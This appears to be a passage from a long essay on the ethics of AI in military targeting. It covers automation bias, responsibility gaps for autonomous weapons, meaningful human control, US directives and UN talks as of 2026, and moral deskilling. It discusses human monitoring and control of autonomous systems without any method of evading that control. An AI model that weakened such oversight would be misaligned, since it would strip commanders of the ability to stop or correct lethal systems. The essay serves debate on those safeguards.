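A soldier without software also relies on information he cannot check, such as a rumour from an informant or a shout of "F-14". Software could give him better information. Devitt describes a study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, of more than 2,000 real incidents in which civilians came to harm. It identified four ways in which AI might have helped:

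- warning that civilians were moving into the area around a target
- comparing new images with the earlier estimate of who was there
- noticing that a force had lost track of its target, for example when it started following the wrong car
- recognising protected symbols, such as the red cross on a hospital roof

Each of these gives the operator a reason to look again and better information, while leaving the moral decision to him. In Holbrook's experiments, people who had first identified civilians were also less willing to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies. Advice to spare someone may therefore be more persuasive than advice to kill, which favours software that issues warnings. The risk is again that operators stop looking for anything the software does not flag.

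Armies can also change when and how the advice appears. A popular proposal is to record the operator's own judgement before showing him the recommendation. This would stop him from starting with the software's conclusion, and it would show investigators afterwards whether he had changed his mind. But it does not guarantee that he will keep to his own judgement. Holbrook's participants all answered before the robot gave its advice, and most still changed their answers when that advice differed. The study had no comparison group that received the advice first, so we cannot tell whether answering first helped.

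Some direct evidence for such measures comes from outside the military. In 2021, the computer scientist Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on people planning healthy meals with an AI: making them decide first, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. As a group, the measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. People liked the most effective versions least, so staff in a busy headquarters would be tempted to switch them off. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that similar measures might help with decisions about killing, but did not test them.

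A second reviewer helps less than we might expect. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated cockpit and found that the crews were as likely to follow wrong automated instructions or miss problems that the automation had missed. Warning participants about automation bias in training reduced the first kind of error but not the second. A second analyst who sees the same score may repeat the first one's mistake, so the second analyst should work from the original records without knowing the score or the first analyst's answer.

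In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. This is a reason not to let analysts blame the software for their errors. But accountability can improve analysts' decisions only if they have the time and information to decide properly. Without these, analysts become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

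An army could also test whether its analysts are really judging the software's recommendations. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. In exercises, an army could add the files of people it knows to be innocent, such as a bus driver with a score of 87, and count how many its analysts approve as targets.

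## When a weapon chooses its own targets, is anyone responsible?

An analyst who spends only 20 seconds on each name still approves each target, but nobody approves the individual targets of an autonomous weapon system. If the system kills a family by mistake, there may be no human decision about that family for anyone to answer for. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a harm warrants blame but nobody meets the conditions for being blamed.

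### Programmer, commander and machine

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally blame a machine's maker or user for what it does, because they can predict and change its behaviour. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias argued that they then lack the control they would need to be blamed fairly. He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

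Robert Sparrow, the critic of the God Machine, applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, so Sparrow asks whom we could charge instead, and rules out each candidate:

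- **The programmer.** If she warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. And if the aircraft really makes its own choices, she controls them no more than parents control their grown-up children.
- **The commander.** An artillery officer answers for shells that go astray, but shells don't choose where to land. The more the aircraft's own choices determine whom it kills, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it.
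- **The machine.** Sparrow thinks that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish only what can suffer.

Sparrow adds that a war is just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe at least this much to the enemies we kill. On this view, it is wrong for an army to use the aircraft.

It seems odd that a machine could be autonomous enough to free its commander from blame but not enough to be blamed itself. Sparrow replies that child soldiers are in this position. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander cannot fully control, but is too young to be fully responsible for them. The example doesn't support Sparrow enough, because we do blame the man who gave the boy the rifle. Sparrow can answer that we blame the man for arming a child, not for each killing the child commits. But if arming the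 child is a serious enough wrong, it is hard to see why we also need someone to blame for each killing.

### The hospital in Kunduz

Pfaff calls his version of the problem an accountability gap. When a conventional weapon kills the wrong people, investigators can in principle trace the deaths to an operator, a designer or somebody else. He argues in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* that when an opaque AI system kills the wrong people, investigators may be unable to tell who made a mistake, or even whether anyone did. Nobody punished Staff Sergeant Bales's commanders for his murders, partly because Bales himself could be punished. If a machine had killed those 16 villagers, there might have been no morally autonomous agent between the commanders and the deaths.

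Pfaff contrasts this with the American air strike on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The strike took place on 3 October 2015, though Pfaff dates it to 2016, when the military published its findings. The crew of a gunship were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized, a few hundred metres from the hospital. They had taken off in a hurry, without a full briefing or a list of protected sites. A missile threat then pushed them off course, and their targeting system directed them to an empty field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had, and chose the hospital. Staff at their headquarters had the hospital's coordinates but did not realise that the crew were about to fire on it. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime.

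Somebody made each of these errors. Pfaff worries that an autonomous weapon could destroy a hospital without any such errors. He cites the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu, who points out that unjust harm can also come from a "job well done" by everyone involved. As evidence, Pfaff points to hiring and criminal justice software that has treated people unfairly although its developers had no such bias. This evidence is weak, because developers can test for bias, and those who don't bother are careless.

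A responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible, is also different from a case in which we don't know who is. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities. Houthi rebels in Yemen claimed the attack, but Pfaff mentions evidence that Iran's allies in Iraq had launched it. Someone was responsible, but the unmanned weapons made it harder to discover who.

### A death without negligence

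To test the replies to Sparrow, we need a case in which everyone did their job well. Suppose a lieutenant installs an autonomous gun at her checkpoint. Its engineers have tested it on tens of thousands of vehicles and told the army about its known weaknesses. It fires wrongly far less often than soldiers do. The lieutenant has read the manual, closed the road to civilians and put up signs. One night a flood carries the signs away, and a family of four drives up the road. Moonlight on their wet roof rack produces a sensor reading that no test had included, and the gun kills them all.

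Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that Sparrow is wrong to think commanders lack control. Although the lieutenant doesn't choose the gun's targets, she can control whether it harms anyone by deciding where and when it operates. This also suggests an answer to Matthias. A man who lets a vicious dog loose beside a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he knows that it bites. Similarly, a commander can know what kinds of mistakes a weapon makes, and how often, without foreseeing any particular one.

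If the lieutenant had put the gun in a crowded market, this would be enough to blame her. But she took a small risk for a good reason, and control alone does not make a person blameworthy. She is accountable for the four deaths in the sense that she must explain her decision, and she has a good explanation.

Perhaps the army is to blame even if no individual is. Isaac Taylor, in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021), argues that the organisations that build and use these weapons can be responsible as groups. Suppose one engineer had seen a few strange readings in wet weather, too few to affect her results, and a surveyor knew that the road flooded. Neither had any reason to contact the other. An army with no procedure for bringing such facts together may be at fault even though both did their jobs properly. This account improves on looking for one guilty person, and it fits many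 of the cases Liu seems to have in mind. But if the army had sensible procedures that still failed to reveal the danger, it is no more to blame than the lieutenant.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability regardless of fault. The army could accept liability for the gun before the lieutenant switches it on. The family's relatives would then know whom to sue, even if nobody was to blame.

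Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding people responsible includes several practices, such as demanding an explanation and imposing a sanction, which are flexible enough to cope with new machines. The lieutenant can explain why she used the gun, and the engineers can correct it. Tigard is right that somebody has to answer for the deaths, but the lieutenant's case still has a gap if a gap means that nobody deserves blame for them.

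In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller question Sparrow's premise about just war. They argue that we should ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that responsibility is not the crucial question. Their approach handles the lieutenant's case best. A careful human sentry could also have mistaken the family for attackers, and we might not have blamed him either. If a just war required a culprit for every wrongful death, no army could justly post sentries. Sparrow might reply that a sentry is at least the kind of being that can be blameworthy, but the family's relatives gain nothing from that if this sentry is innocent.

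So nobody in this case deserves blame, and only Simpson and Müller's reply is fully consistent with that, because they never claimed that someone would always be to blame. But the case may not contain a responsibility gap in the strict sense either. Blame is warranted only if the deaths resulted from culpable wrongdoing, and a gun with no moral capacity cannot commit a crime. The deaths still warrant an explanation and compensation. After Kunduz, the American military paid $6,000 to the families of the dead and $3,000 to each of the injured. A state could pay far more without finding anyone guilty.

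Pfaff considers punishing commanders for whatever their machines do, even if the commanders were not negligent. He objects that this would be unjust and would amount to a ban, because armies would stop using the machines. He is right about punishment, but his objections don't apply to compensation. Making the state pay for every wrongful death would give the army a reason to be careful without punishing commanders who were not negligent.

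His other worry is more serious. People enforce norms by holding each other accountable, and they stop following norms that nobody enforces. If armies record killings by machines as accidents, soldiers have an incentive to use machines even when they don't need to, and to blame the machines for human decisions. This would reverse the moral crumple zone, because the machine would take the blame for the people around it. Real cases will rarely be as clear as the lieutenant's, and an army that investigates itself may be quick to find that nobody was negligent. That calls for better investigations, with full records of what the weapon detected and what its users knew, but it doesn't mean that nobody may use the weapon.

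### Can a machine kill for the right reasons?

Some philosophers would object to a gun that chooses its own targets even if a general accepted full responsibility for everything it did, because the gun cannot act for moral reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make this argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015).

Purves and his colleagues first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. To judge well, a person may need to see certain facts as morally important, or to imagine what an act would be like for somebody else. They think machines can't do this and so can't replicate human moral judgement. The argument about rules is less decisive now that many systems learn from examples instead of relying on rules their programmers wrote. But Purves and his colleagues can still say that a system trained on a million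 human judgements only imitates them.

They also argue that a machine would fall short even if its decisions were as good as a person's. Imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war against them for a just cause, and he enlists. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, but he does it out of hatred. Most of us would rather send somebody else, even if the same people would die. Purves and his colleagues conclude that it matters why a soldier kills, and although an autonomous weapon doesn't hate anyone, it has no good reasons for killing either.

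The comparison is less persuasive than it first seems. The racist disturbs us because he has contempt for the people he kills and we would not trust him to keep obeying the rules. A weapon without reasons is more like a missile, which also doesn't kill for the right reasons. We don't consider that a defect in the missile, and look instead at the reasons of the person who fired it. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that the apparent decisions of an autonomous weapon are really those of the people who programmed and deployed it. If he is right, those people can have the right reasons.

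Still, a missile differs from the gun at the checkpoint, because whoever fires a missile has normally picked the target and has a reason to destroy it. The lieutenant has a reason to protect her soldiers from car bombs, but she has no reason to kill the particular people in this car, since she doesn't know they exist. The same is true of someone who lays a mine. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer weapons that let a person choose the target. Purves and his colleagues accept that other considerations, such as saving lives, could outweigh the objection.

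### Death by machine and human dignity

A related objection concerns the victim. In *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Ulgen (2017) grounds restraints on weapons in human dignity and rejects the utilitarian approach, which would approve of autonomous weapons if they saved enough lives. On her reading of Kant, dignity depends on having the capacities of a rational agent, such as making moral rules and reflecting on one's own conduct, even if one doesn't always use them well. Even unlawful combatants therefore keep their dignity.

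A machine has none of these capacities in Kant's sense. In his terms, it has a price, while the person it kills has dignity. A human soldier deciding whether to kill an enemy can at least recognise him as a fellow rational being and spare him. A machine processes the enemy as a set of sensor readings. On the Kantian argument, an army that leaves the enemy's life to such a machine treats him as an object, which is wrong even if the machine never makes a mistake.

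Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity in any special way. It makes little difference to the victim whether the aircraft that bombed him had a person in it. Artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, and burning to death in a tank is not dignified just because a human decided to fire. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, reviewed the dignity arguments in 2019 and advised her fellow campaigners not to rely on them alone, partly because people mean many different things by dignity.

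These critics are right that a human decision does not make a death dignified, but a Kantian need not claim that it does. The wrong, if there is one, lies in how the people who deploy the weapon treat its targets. On Schaab's reading of Kant, we should ask whether those targets could rationally will the maxim the army acts on. An enemy soldier could perhaps accept a policy of using the gun because it is less likely than a frightened sentry to shoot people who are surrendering. He could hardly accept a policy of using a less accurate gun because it is cheaper. This suggests that dignity rules out careless uses of autonomous weapons but not the weapons as such. Ulgen would object that this argument makes too much depend on consequences, but the consequences matter here only because the target has a reason to care about them.

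### The moral case for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, thinks that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't want revenge for a dead friend. Since it doesn't need to protect itself, it can also wait until somebody shoots at it before it fires. Strawser is one of the philosophers who object that machines cannot kill for the right reasons, but he has also argued that commanders should not, without good reason, expose soldiers to risks that a machine could take for them.

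Suppose, with invented figures, that sentries wrongly fire on 10 in every 10,000 cars and the gun on 1. If 100,000 cars pass through the army's checkpoints in a year, sentries would wrongly fire on 100 of them and guns on 10. Anyone who rejected the guns because nobody could be blamed for those 10 attacks would have to accept 90 more attacks on innocent people just to have somebody to blame.

But nobody has shown that autonomous weapons are this good in a real war. An enemy will look for ways to fool them, and a weapon that performs well on one road may fail on another. We should also compare the gun with a sentry who has its sensors and a warning light, not one who has only his eyes. The equipped sentry might do better than either the gun or the unaided sentry. Even a very accurate weapon could lead to more deaths overall, because, as Pfaff warns, technologies that reduce the risks of fighting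 make governments more willing to fight before they have tried the alternatives.

The case for letting a weapon choose its own targets is strongest where a person has no time to decide and the targets are not people. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Few people object to these, because a sailor could not react in time and destroying a missile violates no one's dignity.

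### What meaningful human control requires

Many people on different sides of this debate agree that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 helped to popularise in 2013. It is harder to say what makes control meaningful. A soldier who presses "approve" whenever a light comes on has some control over the weapon, but little of the kind we care about.

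Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which requires a mechanism that responds to reasons and belongs to the agent. Their version has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
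- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may fairly hold her responsible for it.

Suppose the lieutenant's gun reliably holds its fire when it detects children, raised hands or an ambulance. She would want it to respond to these facts, so it meets the tracking condition. Then she goes on leave. Her replacement thinks the gun is an ordinary camera and leaves it on, and the engineers who understood it have left the company, which kept no records. The gun still holds its fire when it should, but nobody now understands what it can do, so it fails the tracing condition.

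Now suppose a sergeant replaces it with a simple device that fires at anything moving on the road. He built it himself, knows exactly what it does and accepts that he will be to blame for anyone it kills. The device meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition, since it would fire on a child as readily as on a bomber. If it killed a child, the sergeant would be to blame and there would be no responsibility gap, so a rule that requires only that somebody be to blame can permit a terrible weapon.

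Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. That suits cases where a person would only slow down a good system, but a weapon could also meet both conditions while its commander is asleep. Tracking is also hard to verify, because engineers can test only some of the situations in which a moral reason might matter. The gun should not have responded to the wet roof rack, but nobody knew that it would until it had killed four people.

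In medicine, an advance care directive records which treatments a patient wants if she later becomes unable to decide. Devitt, who writes about how bad systems lead good soldiers astray, proposes a similar "advance control directive" for weapons that will act too fast for people to follow, or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. Commanders would deliberate beforehand about what the weapon may do and record their decisions. The lieutenant's directive might allow the gun to fire only at vehicles that pass two barriers, only between midnight and five, and only until the road reopens.

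Writing this would make her think about the people who might use the road, and investigators could later compare what she authorised with what happened. But patients' directives often fail to cover the situation that arises, and war is at least as unpredictable as illness. Unlike a patient, who decides about her own life, the lieutenant decides about other people's. The proposal protects her judgement if she has to be specific and the directive soon expires. If she can authorise the gun to attack "hostile vehicles", it only helps investigators identify whom to blame.

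### The rules in December 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. As of March 2026, its last publicly known revision was in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators. The official summary by the Department of War, as the department now calls itself, adds that people who authorise or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

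The duty on designers is meant to protect human judgement, and the duty on users helps determine whom to blame. But the directive doesn't specify what level of judgement is appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping this ambiguous wording. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and argues that what matters is the judgement people exercise before they deploy one. On that view, the lieutenant has exercised enough judgement by the time she goes to bed. The directive also doesn't cover mines, which kill without anyone choosing the victim.

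Senior officials must review and approve some autonomous weapons. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required this review. The deputy secretary can waive most of it if there is an urgent military need. The review requires senior officials to judge a weapon before the army gets it, but it doesn't give the lieutenant any more time or information.

These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. This protects people's ability to stop a weapon, but monitoring may come too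 late to prevent its first attack on a family.

American targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision the Pentagon approved in April 2026, which foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. The revision says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

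Congress might turn part of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a draft defence bill that a Senate committee completed in June would require appropriate human judgement and would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". A law would be harder to change than a directive, but that responsibility could mean little more than recording someone's name on a form. By mid-November the full Senate had not taken up the bill, and it will expire if Congress does not finish it by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

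Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 military AI projects, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Those principles are non-binding guidance. The office that teaches them had authority to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February.

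No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. Before the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could block the plan.

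CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that on 21 November the conference instead agreed that states would "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. For now, the agreement does not protect anyone's judgement or assign blame. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement, while campaigners complained that it merely postponed the decision.

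The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest (quoted in Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Both prohibitions would protect human judgement. A commander can't sensibly decide in advance to use a weapon if she can't tell what it will do, and if machines may not target people, somebody has to decide to kill each person. The second prohibition would rule out the lieutenant's gun if its sensors were set to detect people. It is less clear how it would apply to a gun that detects cars, since there will usually be people inside.

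## Can moral judgement decay when machines take over its occasions?

Before the lieutenant had an autonomous gun at her checkpoint, she spent two years as a sentry. She learned how drivers behave when they have not seen a signal, and she once almost shot a man who was reaching for his papers. If the gun starts to behave oddly, she can compare what it does with what she would have done. Suppose ten years later her job passes to an officer who has only supervised guns. Nobody has drugged or misled him, but he has never had to decide whether to fire on a car.

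The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls this loss of practised moral judgement "moral deskilling". It affects decisions that people will have to make years later, perhaps when the machine has failed, whereas a drug or a bad recommendation can affect the decision at hand.

### Learning to judge by judging

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice. A child becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first copying an honest adult, and gradually learns how much of the truth to tell, to whom and when. Aristotle called this kind of judgement practical wisdom. People who have it can quickly see what an unfamiliar situation requires.

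Moral skill is only part of virtue. A soldier who knows exactly when to hold his fire, but does so only when an inspector is watching, has the skill without the virtue. Soldiers still need the skill, because without it they will make bad mistakes however much they want to do right.

The idea of deskilling comes from the American writer Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that factory owners had used machines and new management methods to take skilled work away from craftsmen. Vallor accepts that computers have often given people more skilled work, so we have to find out case by case whether a technology deskills its users.

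Vallor expects moral judgement to decay when weapons need only a human supervisor. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and dozens or hundreds of machines to watch, which leaves no time to think about who is in a targeted car. Vallor also argues that nobody is qualified to overrule a decision without having made many similar ones, learned from the mistakes, and been corrected by experts. She imagines a program that defends a government's computers and asks a human to approve each counterattack. If programs have always chosen the counterattacks, nobody on the staff knows how to judge whether one is proportionate.

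Her argument is more convincing for the lieutenant's successor than for the lieutenant, who may keep most of what she learned. An army could therefore supervise its guns well for years and notice the problem only once the last former sentries retire.

Vallor thinks the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines made better choices than soldiers. She compares it with the loss of handicrafts, which many people regret although factories make good chairs. The comparison is weak, because parents whose child was killed by a sentry, when a machine would have spared the child, have little reason to care about the sentry's moral development. Vallor accepts that fewer civilian deaths would count heavily. Her better argument is that soldiers' restraint helps the peace that follows. Augustine thought soldiers needed compassion in battle so that some bond with the enemy would survive the war. Soldiers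 also need moral skill to recognise criminal orders, as Wolfendale argued.

Vallor would limit automation to tasks in which human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leave soldiers plenty of other decisions. She says moral upskilling could come from systems that point out morally important features of the battlefield, or that show soldiers how well their past decisions fit norms such as restraint. A program could help a sentry judge the next car by showing him that he had been quicker to aim at cars full of young men, but not by picking which car he should shoot.

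### Three ways to stop judging

People can also stop using their moral judgement while still taking part in the killing. Supporters of autonomous weapons often point out that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz (2023) reply in *Crimes of Dispassion* that some of the worst killing in history was calm and systematic. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken inhibitions against violence. His account overlaps with Bandura's theory of moral disengagement.

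Kelman called one of these processes authorisation. When a legitimate authority orders or quietly approves of violence, people feel that the decision is no longer theirs. In Vietnam, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara tried to manage the war by numbers, chiefly the count of enemy dead. Troops came to treat almost anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a possible enemy. A medic, Wayne Smith, said the body count rewarded death and ruined the soldiers' values. Renic and Schwarz expect the machine to become the authority, because operators who don't understand its calculations will defer to it, much as in automation bias.

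Routinisation divides killing into small technical tasks. People concentrate on doing each task well, and moral questions come up less often. The United States first justified its drone strikes as attacks on confirmed, high-ranking terrorists, but Renic and Schwarz argue that its standards fell as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. An autonomous weapon could divide the work further, with one team labelling the training images, another setting the threshold for an attack, and an officer switching the weapon on. Doubt about a particular man would then be reduced to a score slightly above the threshold, when it might once have made somebody stop and think.

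Dehumanisation happens when killers stop seeing their victims as people. Prisoners in Nazi camps wore coloured triangles that marked them as Jews, political prisoners, homosexuals and so on, so a guard could deal with the category and ignore the person. Kelman thought this process also dehumanised the perpetrators, who stopped making choices based on their own values. An autonomous weapon also classifies people, by how closely their data resemble a pattern. The person it targets cannot know what the pattern is or explain that he is a civilian.

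Renic and Schwarz say autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide. Their comparison is strongest on fixed categories and divided responsibility. If somebody far away has defined "hostile" too broadly, a Vietnamese farmer and a driver approaching the lieutenant's gun face the same danger, and in both cases the people running the system may feel they have only done their jobs.

The comparison does not extend to purpose. The Nazis organised the camps to persecute and murder people, whereas an army could set an autonomous gun to hold fire in cases of doubt. Kelman was also explaining how ordinary people overcome their reluctance to kill. A gun has no such reluctance, so an army that uses one needs to corrupt fewer people but also has fewer people who might refuse.

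The historical evidence has other limits. Renic and Schwarz chose cases that went badly, and they accept that armies also systematise harmless things, including their own rules of restraint. They mention in a note that dehumanisation in the drone programme happened mainly among policymakers, not crews. Their cases show that people in such systems often stop using their moral judgement, but don't show that they lose the capacity for it.

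### Where Hugh Thompson learned to refuse

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed people at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some fleeing villagers to stop the killing. Vallor regards him as a model of military virtue, but Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that war taught him that virtue. Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and condemned the racism around them. He had been a boy scout and was active in his church.

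Hovd argues that most soldiers make too few moral decisions in combat to form a habit. If war were the only place to learn military virtue, hardly anyone would have it, and civilians would be unfit to oversee an army. He thinks military courage is ordinary courage in a new setting. He also retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger whose sniper team in Afghanistan in 2004 saw a girl of five or six pretending to herd goats while she acted as a lookout for the Taliban. Scharre says the laws of war allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it.

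Vallor's argument that moral skills decay without practice still holds for judgements that depend on knowing the work, such as how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, or whether a driver 80 metres away is frightened. A decent upbringing does not teach anyone to make these judgements. It is much less plausible that supervising guns would make an officer forget that he must not shoot little girls, which he didn't need practice to know.

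Hovd still thinks deskilling is possible, but he locates the danger in the institution. When basketball leagues changed their rules to curb dominant players, those players' skills became less useful, although the players had not changed. In the same way, a new weapon can reduce a good officer's ability to act well by changing what his job lets him see or stop. Hovd is largely untroubled if ethical knowledge moves from soldiers' heads into procedures and software, provided the institution keeps it. But software can contain mistakes, and the army will still need people who can recognise them.

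### Can soldiers practise without a war?

Vallor doubts that textbooks can replace practice, or that a simulator can have the moral seriousness of real combat. Yet most armies are at peace most of the time, so they already depend on study and exercises. Exercises are also better than war in one respect, because a sentry who shoots a farmer in war may never learn of his mistake, whereas an instructor can point it out immediately. By Vallor's own account, expertise requires this kind of correction.

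Some evidence suggests that studying ethics helps. In 2011, the army psychiatrist Christopher Warner and colleagues reported on an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders had discussed battlefield ethics with their soldiers, partly using film clips. Afterwards, fewer soldiers admitted to unethical conduct and more said they would report a comrade who mistreated a non-combatant. But the soldiers may have learned which answers their leaders wanted, and the researchers had no untrained brigade for comparison.

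Practice in war can also make people worse. Aristotle said that bad habits form the same way as good ones. In *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar consider whether armies should use autonomous weapons to spare soldiers from killing. They describe moral injury as a deterioration of character, which a just society ought to prevent. On this view, a soldier who never has to kill may keep a better character than one who has killed often.

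Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) that machines would spare soldiers this burden. He points out that a commander can feel responsible for what a Marine does out of his sight, and thinks operators may feel the same about a robot. His argument is mostly theoretical, and he says there is little research on the psychological effects of using such weapons. If he is right, operators could feel guilty about the machine's decisions without learning how to make better ones.

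Nigel Biggar, a British ethicist, expects soldiers who work with AI to become differently skilled, not deskilled. Guha and Galliott, in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, consider the question important but doubt that deskilling is the right concept. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, replies that a new skill can still be a lesser one, and that deskilling in civilian jobs makes it likely in armies too. He sees early signs of deskilling in the conduct of Israeli soldiers in Gaza, including their mockery of the dead, though he says more research is needed. This conduct is poor evidence for a slow loss of skill, because soldiers have mocked the dead in many wars fought without software, and the hasty target approvals that Israeli officers described began in the first weeks of the war.

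### Virtues or rules for remote forces?

Remote forces would have less need for practical wisdom if they could rely on rules. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, explain why some philosophers favour rules for these forces. Robert Sparrow argues that drone pilots have little use for traditional virtues such as courage, because they are in no danger and make no sacrifices for their comrades. They also kill as part of a team, so one person may be unable to show mercy. Neil Renic and Marcus Schulzke conclude that clear rules would serve such forces better. A pilot in an office has time to work through a complicated rule, which a soldier under fire does not.

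Rebera and Wood think these philosophers exaggerate the change. In 1139 a church council condemned archers and crossbowmen for their "murderous art", but military virtue survived the crossbow. They point to the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that it is surviving drones too. Many of those pilots are in great danger, however, so they are not the people Sparrow has in mind.

A better example is the distant British Reaper pilot who had permission to fire but spared someone who was probably a farmer. Rules can set out what a crew must never do, but somebody still has to decide whether a permitted attack is worth making. Applying the rule against disproportionate harm to civilians also takes judgement. Remote crews therefore need clear rules and enough practice to use them well, and their extra time helps with both.

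### What pilots and doctors have lost

Most of the measurements come from civilian work. In 2014, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. The researchers suggested that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep these skills better. But they had not tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

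A study of colonoscopy provides more direct evidence. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations they did without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients during the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent during the three months after. However, the patients in the two periods were different people, and critics pointed out that the doctors had also become busier.

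Joel Troya and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software marked growths for them. This suggests how the skill of finding growths might fade, since a doctor who waits for the software to mark them gets less practice at searching.

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place, which is the main risk for the lieutenant's successor. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with or without an AI chatbot. After the researchers took the chatbot away, students who had used an ordinary version did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

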